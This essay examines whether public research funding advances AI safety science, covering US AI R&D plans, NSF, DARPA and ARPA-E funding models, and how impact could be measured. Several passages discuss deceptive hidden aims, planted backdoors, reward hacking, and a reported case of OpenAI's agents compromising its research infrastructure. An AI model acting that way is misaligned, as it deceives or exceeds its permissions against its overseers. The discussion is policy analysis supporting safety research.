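# Can government research funding advance AI safety science?

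## Government plans, funding models and how success could be measured

AI safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through failure, attack or unintended aims. Companies that build AI do much of it, and charities pay for some. Since 2016, national governments have also listed safety among the goals of their AI research plans, and public agencies have paid universities and contractors to work on it. Whether that money advances the science depends on whether the grants led to research that nobody would otherwise have done, and whether that research made AI systems safer.

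The effect of government grants on AI safety is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what a grant-holder would have done without the grant, and because the companies that own the systems that most need to be safe seldom disclose which academic results they used. Research is also slow compared with AI development. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of American academic computer science, issued the call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023, and the last projects under it could run into 2028.

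People also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. It includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably act as intended, and robustness research, which studies how well systems keep working under unusual inputs or deliberate attack. An agency may fund one and exclude the other, so any funding total depends on which kinds of research are counted.

### What a national AI research plan is

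A national AI research and development plan sets priorities but normally carries no money of its own, so an agency that agrees with all of it still has to find the funds in its own budget. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the first US plan in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI* (2019), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, described the second version as guidance for the agencies that fund research.

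Funding follows a separate process. OSTP and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tell agencies which research to favour. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) covers one such instruction, a September 2025 memo from the heads of the two offices to agency heads, setting priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. Agencies draw up their requests, and OMB reviews them with OSTP's help, according to NITRD (2026), the programme that coordinates federal computing research. The President then sends a combined request to Congress, which decides how much to grant. Safety research can be left out at any of these stages even while AI remains the top priority, because an instruction to favour AI does not specify how much of the money should go to making it safe.

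Government funding may again differ from stated priorities. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for a new strategic plan for AI research, and the American Institute of Physics reported that the new plan's likely priorities include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it behaves as it does. Only budgets and lists of awards will show whether the government funds this work.

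### How three agencies choose projects and stop them

Researchers propose the topic for an investigator-initiated grant, while the funder sets it for directed funding. Erica Fuchs, who studies technology policy at Carnegie Mellon University, also distinguishes funding by who controls the work once it has begun. Her 2019 slides, *ARPA*, put the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that backs scientists to follow their own ideas, at one extreme on both counts. They put agencies modeled on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) at the other. In those agencies, a mission determines the topic and staff keep some control over the project.

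The NSF falls between them. It gives many investigator-initiated grants but also issues calls on fixed topics, such as the 2023 safety call. NSF staff and two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, chose the subject, and researchers at American universities and non-profit organisations proposed projects within it. An NSF programme officer read each proposal and, under the standard procedure, sent it to outside experts, usually three to ten. The reviewers judged how much the project might advance knowledge and benefit society, and in this call they also judged the applicant's plan for establishing and testing safety. The programme officer considered their advice and made a recommendation to a division director, who decided whether to fund the project, though only a grants officer could commit the money.

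Awards under the call were worth up to $800,000 over three years or up to $1.5 million over four. Grant-holders had to file annual reports and attend a yearly meeting, and a missing report could delay later payments, but the NSF did not require projects to pass a technical test midway to keep their funding.

NSF has since changed parts of this procedure. In a December 2025 staff memo, NSF (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two and allowed a staff member to write one of them when outside reviewers are hard to find. Programme officers may now recommend an award without a panel discussion. The agency made these changes because it had lost staff and a 43-day government shutdown had left it with a backlog. But the memo also requires the NSF's chief science officer to approve recommended awards, to keep them in line with an executive order on grants that President Trump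 issued in August 2025.

That order requires agencies to include a term allowing "termination for convenience" in discretionary grants, as the law blog Inside Government Contracts explains in *White House Issues Executive Order Focused on Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025). An agency can then stop paying even if the researcher is not at fault. The order also makes peer review advisory. AIP notes that programme officers and division directors at the NSF are career civil servants, so the order shifts influence from them to political appointees.

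Agencies can already end a grant that no longer serves their goals or priorities, and a proposed rule would extend this power. *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that OMB and 41 other agencies want to be able to end or suspend a grant whenever they judge that to be in their own interest. They also want senior appointees to check awards against the President's priorities before issuing them. In a September briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) added that appointees would have to use their own judgement and not defer to peer review. OMB had aimed to finish the rule by October 2026, but it was still a proposal in early December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reported on the objections to it. The second Trump administration has already terminated billions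 of dollars' worth of awards under the existing terms, so researchers can rely less than before on a four-year grant lasting its full term.

DARPA is designed to give its staff wide discretion. The Defense Department founded the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In 2019, DARPA had about 100 people and a budget of about $3 billion. The central role belongs to the programme manager, a technical specialist who stays for three to five years. Fuchs describes the manager as the point to which other people's ideas flow. The manager visits laboratories, runs workshops, notices when several groups are exploring the same possibility, and funds small trials before proposing a full programme.

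Fuchs quotes one manager's account that shows how little paperwork the early steps can take. A researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles brought the manager a chart with two data points, suggesting that the electrical properties of silicon-germanium, a semiconductor, changed predictably with the share of germanium. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which arrived by fax the next day. Without convening a panel, the manager sent a small sum, then called a contact at IBM, learned that the company had seen the same effect, and funded that work too, with about $2 million.

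Once a programme is running, DARPA controls it much more tightly than the NSF would. Programmes usually last three to five years and run in phases. Managers set milestones for each phase, and a team that misses them can lose its place in the next. How strictly DARPA does this has varied with its directors. Fuchs associates "mid-term exams" with George Heilmeier in the 1970s and milestones and phases with Tony Tether in the 2000s, while in the 1960s the agency cared more about scientific merit and independence.

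This arrangement, known as the ARPA model, is directed funding in which programme managers on short terms design programmes, choose projects, and redirect or end them. In 2007 Congress authorised ARPA-E, which applies the model to energy research. Its programme directors choose the technical problem, invite applications and have outside reviewers score them, but do not have to follow the scores. Projects typically last up to about three years. The director negotiates milestones with each team, and the agency can end a project early.

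The armed forces may buy what DARPA develops, but ARPA-E, which was modeled on DARPA, has no such customer. It depends on private firms to adopt its results, which Fuchs lists among the known difficulties of the ARPA model. Public funders of AI safety are mostly in the same position as ARPA-E, since private companies build the leading AI systems. Whether the model suits a given problem is a theoretical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the state of the field.

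### Neglected problems and pre-paradigmatic fields

People often conflate two arguments for public funding of AI safety. The first is that the problem is neglected, meaning that it gets less work than its importance warrants because neither markets nor academic careers reward it. The second is that the field is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no agreed questions, methods or standards of success. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used "paradigm" for the shared examples and assumptions that let a scientific community do detailed work. The two arguments are distinct because a neglected problem can be well defined, and people working on a popular problem can disagree about what would count as solving it.

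Adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand inputs that an attacker has altered to fool it, is a well-defined problem, at least for image classifiers. Take an image *x* with the correct label *y*, and let the attacker add any change *δ* that alters no pixel by more than a small amount *ε*. The model *f* is robust on that image if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y* for every permitted *δ*, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images for which this holds. Measuring that share can be difficult, because it means finding the worst possible change, and stronger attacks have broken many published defences. Still, two laboratories that have never been in touch can compare results. Around 2013, when few people in machine learning worked on the problem, they could already write it down in roughly this form. Within a few years it was one of the busiest topics in the field. The neglect ended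 and the definition stayed much the same. (Whether the definition captures what real attackers do is another matter, since they have no reason to respect a limit on pixels.)

Detecting deceptive aims is a different sort of problem, because a model that behaves well in every test may have the aims its developers intended, or it may have learned that good behaviour under test serves some other aim. Its answers look the same in both cases, so more ordinary testing does not settle which is true. Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a model and check whether a method finds it, but a method that passes this check may still miss an aim that arose unplanned during training. There is also no agreed test of whether a model has an aim at all. If ten times as many people worked on the problem, it would no longer be neglected, but it would still be pre-paradigmatic.

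Money can relieve neglect fairly directly, by paying people to work on a topic. In a pre-paradigmatic field, the funder also has to pay for the work of deciding what to measure. Until that is done, reviewers have no common standard for ranking proposals, and managers cannot easily set milestones. The 2023 NSF call illustrates the difficulty. Among the failures the NSF named was a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the central worry of alignment research. Yet it also required applicants to define safety in precise mathematical or empirical terms and show how to validate that definition, and it returned without review any proposal that lacked these parts. This requirement is sensible where an accepted measure exists, but it is hard to meet for a project that aims to find one. The NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so much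 of the work on adversarial robustness did not qualify either, even though that field has clear definitions.

### From a plan to reduced risk

For public funding to make AI safer, a sequence of things has to happen:

plan → budget → awards → papers and tools → use by developers → reduced risk

A government plan can lose its effect at any step between setting a priority and reducing harm. Congress may not fund the priority. The agency may spend the money on related topics that are easier to review. Grant-holders may publish results that no developer adopts, or developers may adopt a tool that performs well on a benchmark but does little to prevent the failures that cause harm. Evidence that one step worked is therefore only weak evidence that later steps will.

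The early links are also much easier to measure. Budgets and awards are public records, and researchers acknowledge their grants in their papers. For the middle of the chain, the NSF collects reports from grant-holders on their publications, participants and other products. But its test of success for the 2023 programme, which lies further along the chain, was whether developers of future systems could explain informally why those systems were safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. The NSF cannot establish that from a list of publications. In its general principles for reviewing grants, it partly acknowledges the difficulty, saying that assessing a small project's wider effects in isolation is unlikely to mean much and that it may be better to assess many projects together.

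Assessment is harder still for the ARPA model. Fuchs calls large-scale causal evaluation of it "elusive". DARPA's stated purpose is to prevent technological surprise, and counts of patents or papers are a poor measure of surprises that did not occur. One great success can also justify many failures, and an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance will rarely succeed before politicians have to decide whether to renew the programme. This is a fair point about averages, but it is compatible with almost any run of failures, so a funder that relies on it should at least be able to say in advance what result would count against the programme.

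The final outcome, less harm from AI, is almost impossible to measure directly. Analysts can record how often an attack succeeds or how many incidents companies report. But the harms that most concern safety researchers are rare or have not happened yet, so a year without them is poor evidence that research prevented them.

Additionality, meaning the research that would not have existed without a grant, is hard to measure at every stage after the award. Counting the papers that acknowledge an agency does not measure it. In a hypothetical case, an agency funds ten groups and each publishes three papers on AI safety, so thirty papers acknowledge the agency. Seven of the groups were already working on the subject, and a private foundation would have paid for the same work, so their twenty-one papers would have appeared anyway. The other three groups moved into safety from medical imaging because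 of the grant. The agency's money therefore added nine safety papers, and medicine lost whatever those three groups would have written instead.

The count can also miss papers that the grant made possible. Suppose the foundation no longer needs to fund the seven groups and spends its money on two new ones, which write three safety papers each. Those six papers also exist because of the public grant, although none of them mentions it, so the true figure rises from nine to fifteen. An evaluator who has only the thirty acknowledgements cannot tell whether the grant led to nine, fifteen or thirty papers. To find out, she needs to know what similar researchers did without the money, such as those whose applications the agency narrowly turned down.

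## The argument for directed public funding and where it can fail

The case for directed public funding is that a grant can lead to safety research that companies, charities and universities would not have done by themselves. It rests on five premises:

1. Firms underinvest in safety knowledge that others can use.
2. Money can draw able researchers to the problem.
3. Officials can name the right problems.
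4. Officials can judge progress soon enough to change course.
5. Developers will adopt the results.

A project has to satisfy all five conditions before it makes AI safer. If each had an 80% chance of holding, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. A funder with many projects could accept those odds. But the chances are not independent, because the methods developers most want to adopt are often ones they would have paid for anyway.

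### Why firms might do too little

The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow argued around 1960 that a firm that makes a discovery bears the whole cost, while its competitors share the benefit. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims in a model would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five AI companies. The method would be worth $20 million in total, but no single company will pay for it unless it can charge the others. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, give this as the economic reason for public research funding, and add that it can apply to late development as well as early science. AI safety has the further problem that an accident may mostly hurt people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

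Firms still have good reasons to do some safety work, because a model that ignores instructions or leaks data loses customers. They also respond when a failure harms them directly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026. Firms are more likely to underinvest where failures are rare and severe, or where the knowledge would help rivals just as much, as with a good test or a report that a promising method does not work.

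Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This is a low estimate, because the company counted work that served safety and capability equally as capability work. It does not prove underinvestment, since nobody knows what the right share would be. 6% of a leading lab's research computing is probably more than any university safety group can afford, so a public funder would add little by paying for the same kind of experiment.

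Public money can also displace private money, which economists call crowding out. The evidence from other industries is mixed. When Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of studies in 2000, about a third of them found that public research funding replaced private spending. None of those studies concerned AI labs, where crowding out might do harm beyond wasting money, because a lab that no longer needs to run a safety project may use the freed staff and chips to build more capable models.

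Some indirect evidence suggests that computing power moves in this way. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. Within a week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI concluded that computing power under new controls will naturally move to other uses. Computing power freed by a public grant would probably also be put to other uses.

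### When safety research makes AI more capable

The standard example of safety research that also raised capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential version in 2017, to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. A person looks at two outputs, *A* and *B*, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each output a score *r* that predicts these choices:

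P(*A* preferred to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*))))

Equal scores mean an even chance that the person prefers *A*, and a large gap means the person almost certainly prefers the higher-scoring option. The system is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In the 2017 paper, about 900 such comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In 2022, OpenAI applied the technique to language models. Evaluators preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same technique, which had come from alignment research and made language models better behaved and much easier to sell.

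Critics consider this harmful because the commercial success drew in investment and left less time for harder safety problems. Christiano replied in 2023 that developers would soon have found something similar, that the effect on the pace of AI was modest, and that researchers needed a basic method before they could study how it fails. This is a plausible defence of the research but a poor argument for a public grant, because if firms would soon have developed RLHF anyway, a grant would have added little safety.

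A funder can guard against this by asking how much a method improves safety beyond what a more capable model would achieve without it. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capability, so a developer could improve them just by building a more capable model.

### People, computers and access to models

Most research money pays salaries, and the supply of trained scientists grows slowly. The economist Austan Goolsbee therefore argued in 1998 that some extra government funding raises scientists' pay without producing more science. He estimated that studies that ignore this may overstate the effect of research funding by 30 to 50%. The problem could be worse in AI, where universities compete with companies that pay far more. Grants are more likely to attract students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who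 need time to learn the subject. Economists studying biomedicine have measured the costs of changing topic.

Access to the most advanced models is harder to buy. Testing whether a method works on them may require a model's internal parameters or control over its training, and companies keep both to themselves. Even invited outsiders face limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

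A government has more bargaining power than a university. Britain's £15 million Alignment Project obtained computing resources from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. £15 million can also matter in a small field. The largest charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

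### What money buys when AI does part of the research

AI systems now do much of the work that grants used to pay people for. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company defines leading as completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

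Some of this work is alignment research. In one experiment, Anthropic studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more able than themselves. Let *w* be the weak model's score on a task, *c* the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and *s* its score after training on the weak model's answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

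(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

so 0 means that the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches its full ability. Two researchers spent seven days on four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 or $22 per agent-hour, Anthropic reports. At that price, the $800,000 available for a three-year award under the 2023 NSF call would pay for 44 such experiments.

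In August 2026 Anthropic went further and had its agents work on ten alignment failures. The agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. The fixes also worked on tests withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These gains are large, but they came on problems with a measurable score. Anthropic notes that the weak-supervision task differs from most current alignment research in having one. High scores can also be misleading. The Decoder reported that the weak-supervision result disappeared in production.

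If agents make research attempts easy, the scarce inputs are good questions, trustworthy tests and computing power. People still set research priorities at OpenAI, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents produced in August. The company expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

Researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing power for experiments. Ten times the labour alone gives about 3.5 times the progress, while ten times both gives ten times the progress. METR had tentatively attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that a company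 whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for them. The exponents describe AI development in general, and safety research may differ, but a university group with capable agents and few chips would face the same constraint.

The agents are also expensive at the rate the labs use them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at list prices. At that rate, one academic would spend an $800,000 award in 333 working days, leaving nothing for salaries. A grant designed mainly to support doctoral students may therefore buy too little of what the work now needs.

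Automation also changes which research is worth funding publicly. Labs can run AI agents on any safety problem that has a reliable score, and they have more computing power than publicly funded researchers. Grants are likely to add more on problems without such a score, especially when researchers are trying to create one. But officials also find this research the hardest to specify and judge.

### Naming problems before there is a paradigm

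Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes science at this stage, using early eighteenth-century research on electricity as one example. Some experimenters thought attraction was the basic phenomenon, others gave repulsion equal weight, and a third group started from conduction. They had no shared theory for separating important facts from trivial ones, so each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained much of the jar's behaviour, and most researchers came to accept it as a starting point. They could then stop arguing about foundations and work on detailed puzzles.

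An official funding electrical research in 1740 could not have written a neutral call for proposals. A call for work on attraction would have favoured one school of thought, and might have excluded the work that led to the Leyden jar.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, used Kuhn's term in a 2021 guide to warn newcomers that alignment had no settled way of framing its problems. Researchers still disagree about where to start. Some look for aims inside models, some study the incentives that training creates, and others assume a model may be hostile and try to limit the damage it could do.

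Others think that much of the field is ready for ordinary research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, set out five problems and suggested experiments for each. One was reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors, proposed a research agenda in four areas for the machine learning community. Both papers imply that funders need not wait until the field's foundations are settled, though neither claims that they are.

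Engineering history offers some support for this view, since engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat. But a bad steam engine stalled or burst, and its builders learned from that. Developers may get no such warning when an AI system has hidden aims, so the comparison applies better to problems such as robustness, where failures are visible.

Kuhn's account also contains an argument for directed funding. Once scientists share a paradigm, they tend to choose problems they expect it to help them solve. Kuhn observed that this can cut them off from problems that matter to society but do not make good puzzles. Machine learning researchers have similar habits, because a higher score on a familiar benchmark is easier to publish than an attempt to define a new problem. Officials may be well placed to judge that hidden aims in AI systems deserve more attention,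 but they are less qualified to decide how to define or detect them. A funding call that supports several rival approaches is therefore safer than one that prescribes a definition.

### Which problems suit the ARPA model

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research that serves a mission with goals managers can quantify and track, concerns a technology on a "nascent S-curve", and takes place in an inefficient innovation system, where obstacles stop firms from turning good ideas into products.

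An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the research effort spent on it. Performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. A simple version is

*P* = *M* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*E* − *E*₀)))

where *P* is performance, *M* its limit, *E* the effort so far, *E*₀ the effort at the midpoint, and *k* the steepness. A little more effort improves performance at the rate *kP*(1 − *P*/*M*), which is highest at the midpoint. When performance is at 5% of its limit, the same effort brings less than a fifth of the improvement it would bring there.

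A nascent S-curve is the flat early stage of a technology's development, when few people have explored it and returns are too low to attract many private investors. An ARPA programme funds several technologies at this stage, and its managers move money towards those that start to climb.

Managers need a measure of performance to do this. ARPA-E's 2010 programme on grid energy storage required applicants to project a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the model would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an American programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain.

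Alignment has a clear mission, to make AI reliably act as intended, but progress is hard to measure. In this respect it is closer to understanding the brain than to lowering the price of electricity per kilowatt-hour. Parts of the problem do have usable measures, such as the share of deliberately planted backdoors that a method finds. An ARPA-style programme could set milestones for these parts, as long as its managers kept checking that a better score still meant a safer model.

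Much alignment research also looks nascent, because methods exist but few people have worked on them. Placing a technology on an S-curve, however, requires an agreed measure of progress. When a method targets hidden aims that arise during training, a run of poor results could mean that the method is young or that it will never work. The systems under study also keep changing. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic improves its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though Lorica notes that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A method that looks good in the first year of a three-year programme may have to work on very different models by the end.

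Alignment most clearly meets the condition of having an inefficient innovation system, though the obstacles differ from those in energy. A new battery needs factories and has to compete with established suppliers from the start, whereas a developer can copy a published alignment method into its next training run at little cost. But outsiders cannot easily test their methods on the best models, and few customers will pay extra to avoid a rare disaster.

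The ARPA model therefore fits the measurable parts of alignment better than the rest. For the other parts, a funder might do better to back promising people and let them change direction. Azoulay and colleagues cite earlier work showing that biomedical scientists given this freedom by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute published more high-impact papers than similar scientists whose public grants had predefined aims. They also warn against copying only parts of the ARPA model, because its practices support one another. An agency that imposed milestones without letting its managers revise them might make research more rigid and gain few of the model's benefits.

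### Whether developers will use the results

Developers adopted RLHF quickly because it improved their products. They have less reason to adopt a method that slows a model down, costs more to run or makes it refuse useful requests. Safety researchers call these drawbacks the "alignment tax".

Public funding can therefore add much only for a fairly narrow range of methods. If a method makes products better, firms will probably develop it themselves, and if it makes them much worse, firms may ignore it. The best candidates are methods between these extremes that are expensive or risky to discover but cheap to use. Governments can widen the range by requiring safety measures by law or as a condition of their own purchases. They can also fund tests that regulators will use whether or not developers like them.

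ARPA-E, which has no government customer, has a team to help bring its results to market. A National Academies committee recommended rethinking that team's work. But Azoulay and colleagues do not think a guaranteed buyer is essential. The military now accounts for a small part of demand for many technologies it needs, such as microprocessors, yet DARPA still tries to influence their development.

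Results can also reach developers through the people they hire. A doctoral student who works on a public grant and then joins a lab brings the methods along, often without a citation that an evaluator could find. Low visible adoption is therefore weaker evidence that the funding failed than it seems.

### Evidence that would count for or against each premise

| Premise | What to expect if it is true | What would count against it |
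|---|---|---|
| Firms underinvest in shared safety knowledge | Grant-holders produce work that labs were not doing, and labs do not cut their own safety work in response | Labs publish similar results at about the same time without public money |
| Money can draw able researchers | Winners move into safety and stay after the grant ends, more often than applicants who narrowly missed out | Winners relabel work they already had under way, or salaries rise and the number of researchers does not |
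| Officials can name the right problems | Researchers without grants take up the problems in the calls, and those problems turn out to matter in deployed systems | The main advances come from topics or approaches that the calls excluded |
| Officials can judge progress in time | Projects that do well at early reviews go on to work on newer models, and managers move money away from those that do badly | Methods meet their milestones and then fail on the next generation of models |
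| Developers will adopt the results | Labs use the methods or hire the people who built them, and the failures in question become rarer | Labs adopt only the methods that also improve their products |

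## What national AI research plans promised and what money followed

*The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) called for research on several central problems of alignment six years before the release of ChatGPT. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, devoted one of the plan's seven strategies, Strategy 4, to safety and security, and kept it in the 2019 and 2023 revisions. Federal spending on AI research rose over the same years, but the published totals do not show how much went to safety.

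### Three versions of the safety strategy

In 2016 the council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. A system may meet conditions its designers never considered, its behaviour may change as it learns after deployment, and people may respond to it in ways that affect its safety. The other reason was "goal misspecification", which means that the goal a system receives may differ from the one its programmers meant, because human aims are hard to translate into instructions for a computer.

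The council wanted more research on explaining AI decisions, building trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and long-term safety. Verification checks whether a system meets its formal specification, and validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. A system that maximises a badly chosen score can pass verification but fail validation.

The long-term part concerned systems that might one day rewrite their own software. The council asked for ways to check that such a system still follows its designers' original goals, to confine it during evaluation, to let it learn what people value, and to give it values that provably stay the same when it modifies itself. Alignment researchers were already working on such problems, and the council cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published four months earlier.

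In a companion report, a committee of the same council judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies those concerns, reproduced the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The committee reasoned that the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: the government should deal with present security, privacy and safety problems and invest in research on longer-term capabilities. This argument is reasonable for robustness, where today's failures resemble the ones people fear later. It is weaker for hidden aims, because fixing a privacy leak teaches researchers little about whether a model is only pretending to behave well.

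The National Science and Technology Council's second version of the plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), kept the 2016 text on long-term safety and added several paragraphs, mostly about attacks. Researchers had learned that attackers could fool a model with altered inputs, corrupt its training data, or recover private information from it. The council conceded that technical solutions "remain elusive" and asked for algorithms with provable guarantees against whole classes of attacker. Such a guarantee would cover every change an attacker could make within a set limit, whereas ordinary testing shows only that nobody has yet found a successful attack. The council also wanted new measures and benchmarks for the safety of increasingly powerful systems.

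By May 2023, large language models had made testing a more urgent problem. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) focused mainly on how much testing is enough to show that a system is safe when its behaviour varies from run to run and nobody can fully explain it. The council called for testing methods that could keep up with larger models and for ways to let researchers outside the richest companies study those models. It also called for formal verification and for methods of testing systems built from many AI and conventional parts, since parts that are safe separately may interact badly.

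The 2023 text is more direct about extreme risks. It mentions the "existential risk" associated with artificial general intelligence, and specification gaming, which is much the same as reward hacking. But it replaces the four research directions from 2016 with one sentence stating that the risks are hard to quantify and need additional research. The 2016 version would have been more useful to an official writing a call for proposals on alignment.

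| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Misspecified goals, opaque models, unpredictable environments | Attacks on models and training data | How much testing is enough, especially for large models |
| Research requested on long-term risks | Checking goals, confinement, value learning, stable values | Same text as 2016 | "Additional research" |
| Target, budget or deadline for safety | None | None | None |

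The council left the spending decisions to agencies. In 2016 it recommended a framework for carrying out the plan and said new funding programmes "may" be needed. Strategy 4 has no target like ARPA-E's $100 per kilowatt-hour for energy storage, and the council made no agency responsible for answering its 2023 question about testing.

This lack of commitment may help explain why the strategy was so easy to keep, since nobody had to give up money for it. Safety had broad support under presidents of both parties. Nearly 50 people and organisations responded to the consultation for the 2019 plan, and none asked the government to drop any of the seven strategies. The 2023 plan drew more than 60 responses, and the Executive Office of the President wrote in the introduction that most of them raised either the ethical and social effects of AI or its safety and security.

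One recommendation from 2016 did lead to action. The council suggested forming a group dedicated to coordinating AI research across agencies, which the government lacked. A working group now does this and led the 2019 revision.

### What agencies reported as progress

The National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), published in July, describes what agencies had done. Of the 21 agencies and offices in its summary table, 11 had done some work on safety and security. The chapter on Strategy 4 lists 20 activities, but only two, both from DARPA, include a measured technical result.

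One result comes from Semantic Forensics, a programme to detect manipulated media. Its researchers built a model that looks for anomalies such as lips slightly out of step with speech, and it reached an average precision of nearly 90%, better than earlier models trained in a similar way. Precision usually means

true detections / (true detections + false alarms)

so at 90%, about one in ten videos that the model flagged would be genuine. Precision does not reveal how many manipulated videos the model missed. The work also protects people from misuse of AI, and would not make the AI system that produced the video any safer.

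The other result is from Assured Autonomy, in which researchers built a system that warns a landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway. In eight test flights in commercial airspace, it gave no false warnings and missed nothing. The test conditions were realistic, but the sample was small. If flights are independent, a system that fails on 31% of them still has about a 5% chance of completing eight without a failure (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). Eight clean flights are therefore compatible with a failure rate far too high for aviation, though each flight may have included many separate chances to fail.

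The other 18 entries describe activities. The Department of Homeland Security was studying the risks of its own AI systems, and the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency was developing mathematics for checking AI results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, had set up an AI Safety Institute and a consortium with more than 200 members. Another agency had received 1,476 comments on AI accountability. Some of this may have been useful, but the entries don't include enough information to judge.

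The 2016 plan contains a better example of a result that someone used. In 2003, NASA developed software to detect faults in complex machinery, and later used it to monitor the space shuttle and the International Space Station. A company licensed the software in 2012. Lockheed Martin then spent $70,000 testing it on a military transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times that amount through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. Most alignment methods will not save their users money in this way.

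The council presented the 20 activities as a response to the 2023 plan, but several are older than that plan, so it is unclear how many would have existed without a national plan. The NSF issued its call on safe learning systems in February 2023, and the request for comments on accountability followed in April, a month before the plan came out. NIST was running a public challenge for TrojAI, a programme announced in 2018 by IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. TrojAI concerns trojans, hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

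Many of the other entries look like work the agencies needed to do anyway. NASA has to verify flight software, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has to decide which AI tools are safe to use in its hospitals. The list also includes the NSF's cybersecurity programme, which is not specific to AI. Probably only a minority of the 20 exist because of any of the three plans, though the report has no evidence to show how many.

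Programmes on attacks against AI are the best candidates for funding that resulted from a plan. The 2016 plan called for research on this subject, and by February 2019 IARPA had announced two AI security programmes, TrojAI and SAILS, and DARPA had announced GARD, on deceptive inputs. The timing fits, but IARPA's director and an NSF division director had co-chaired the task force that wrote the plan, and DARPA had a member on it. These officials may have put subjects into the plan that their agencies already meant to fund, in which case the plan itself would have added little.

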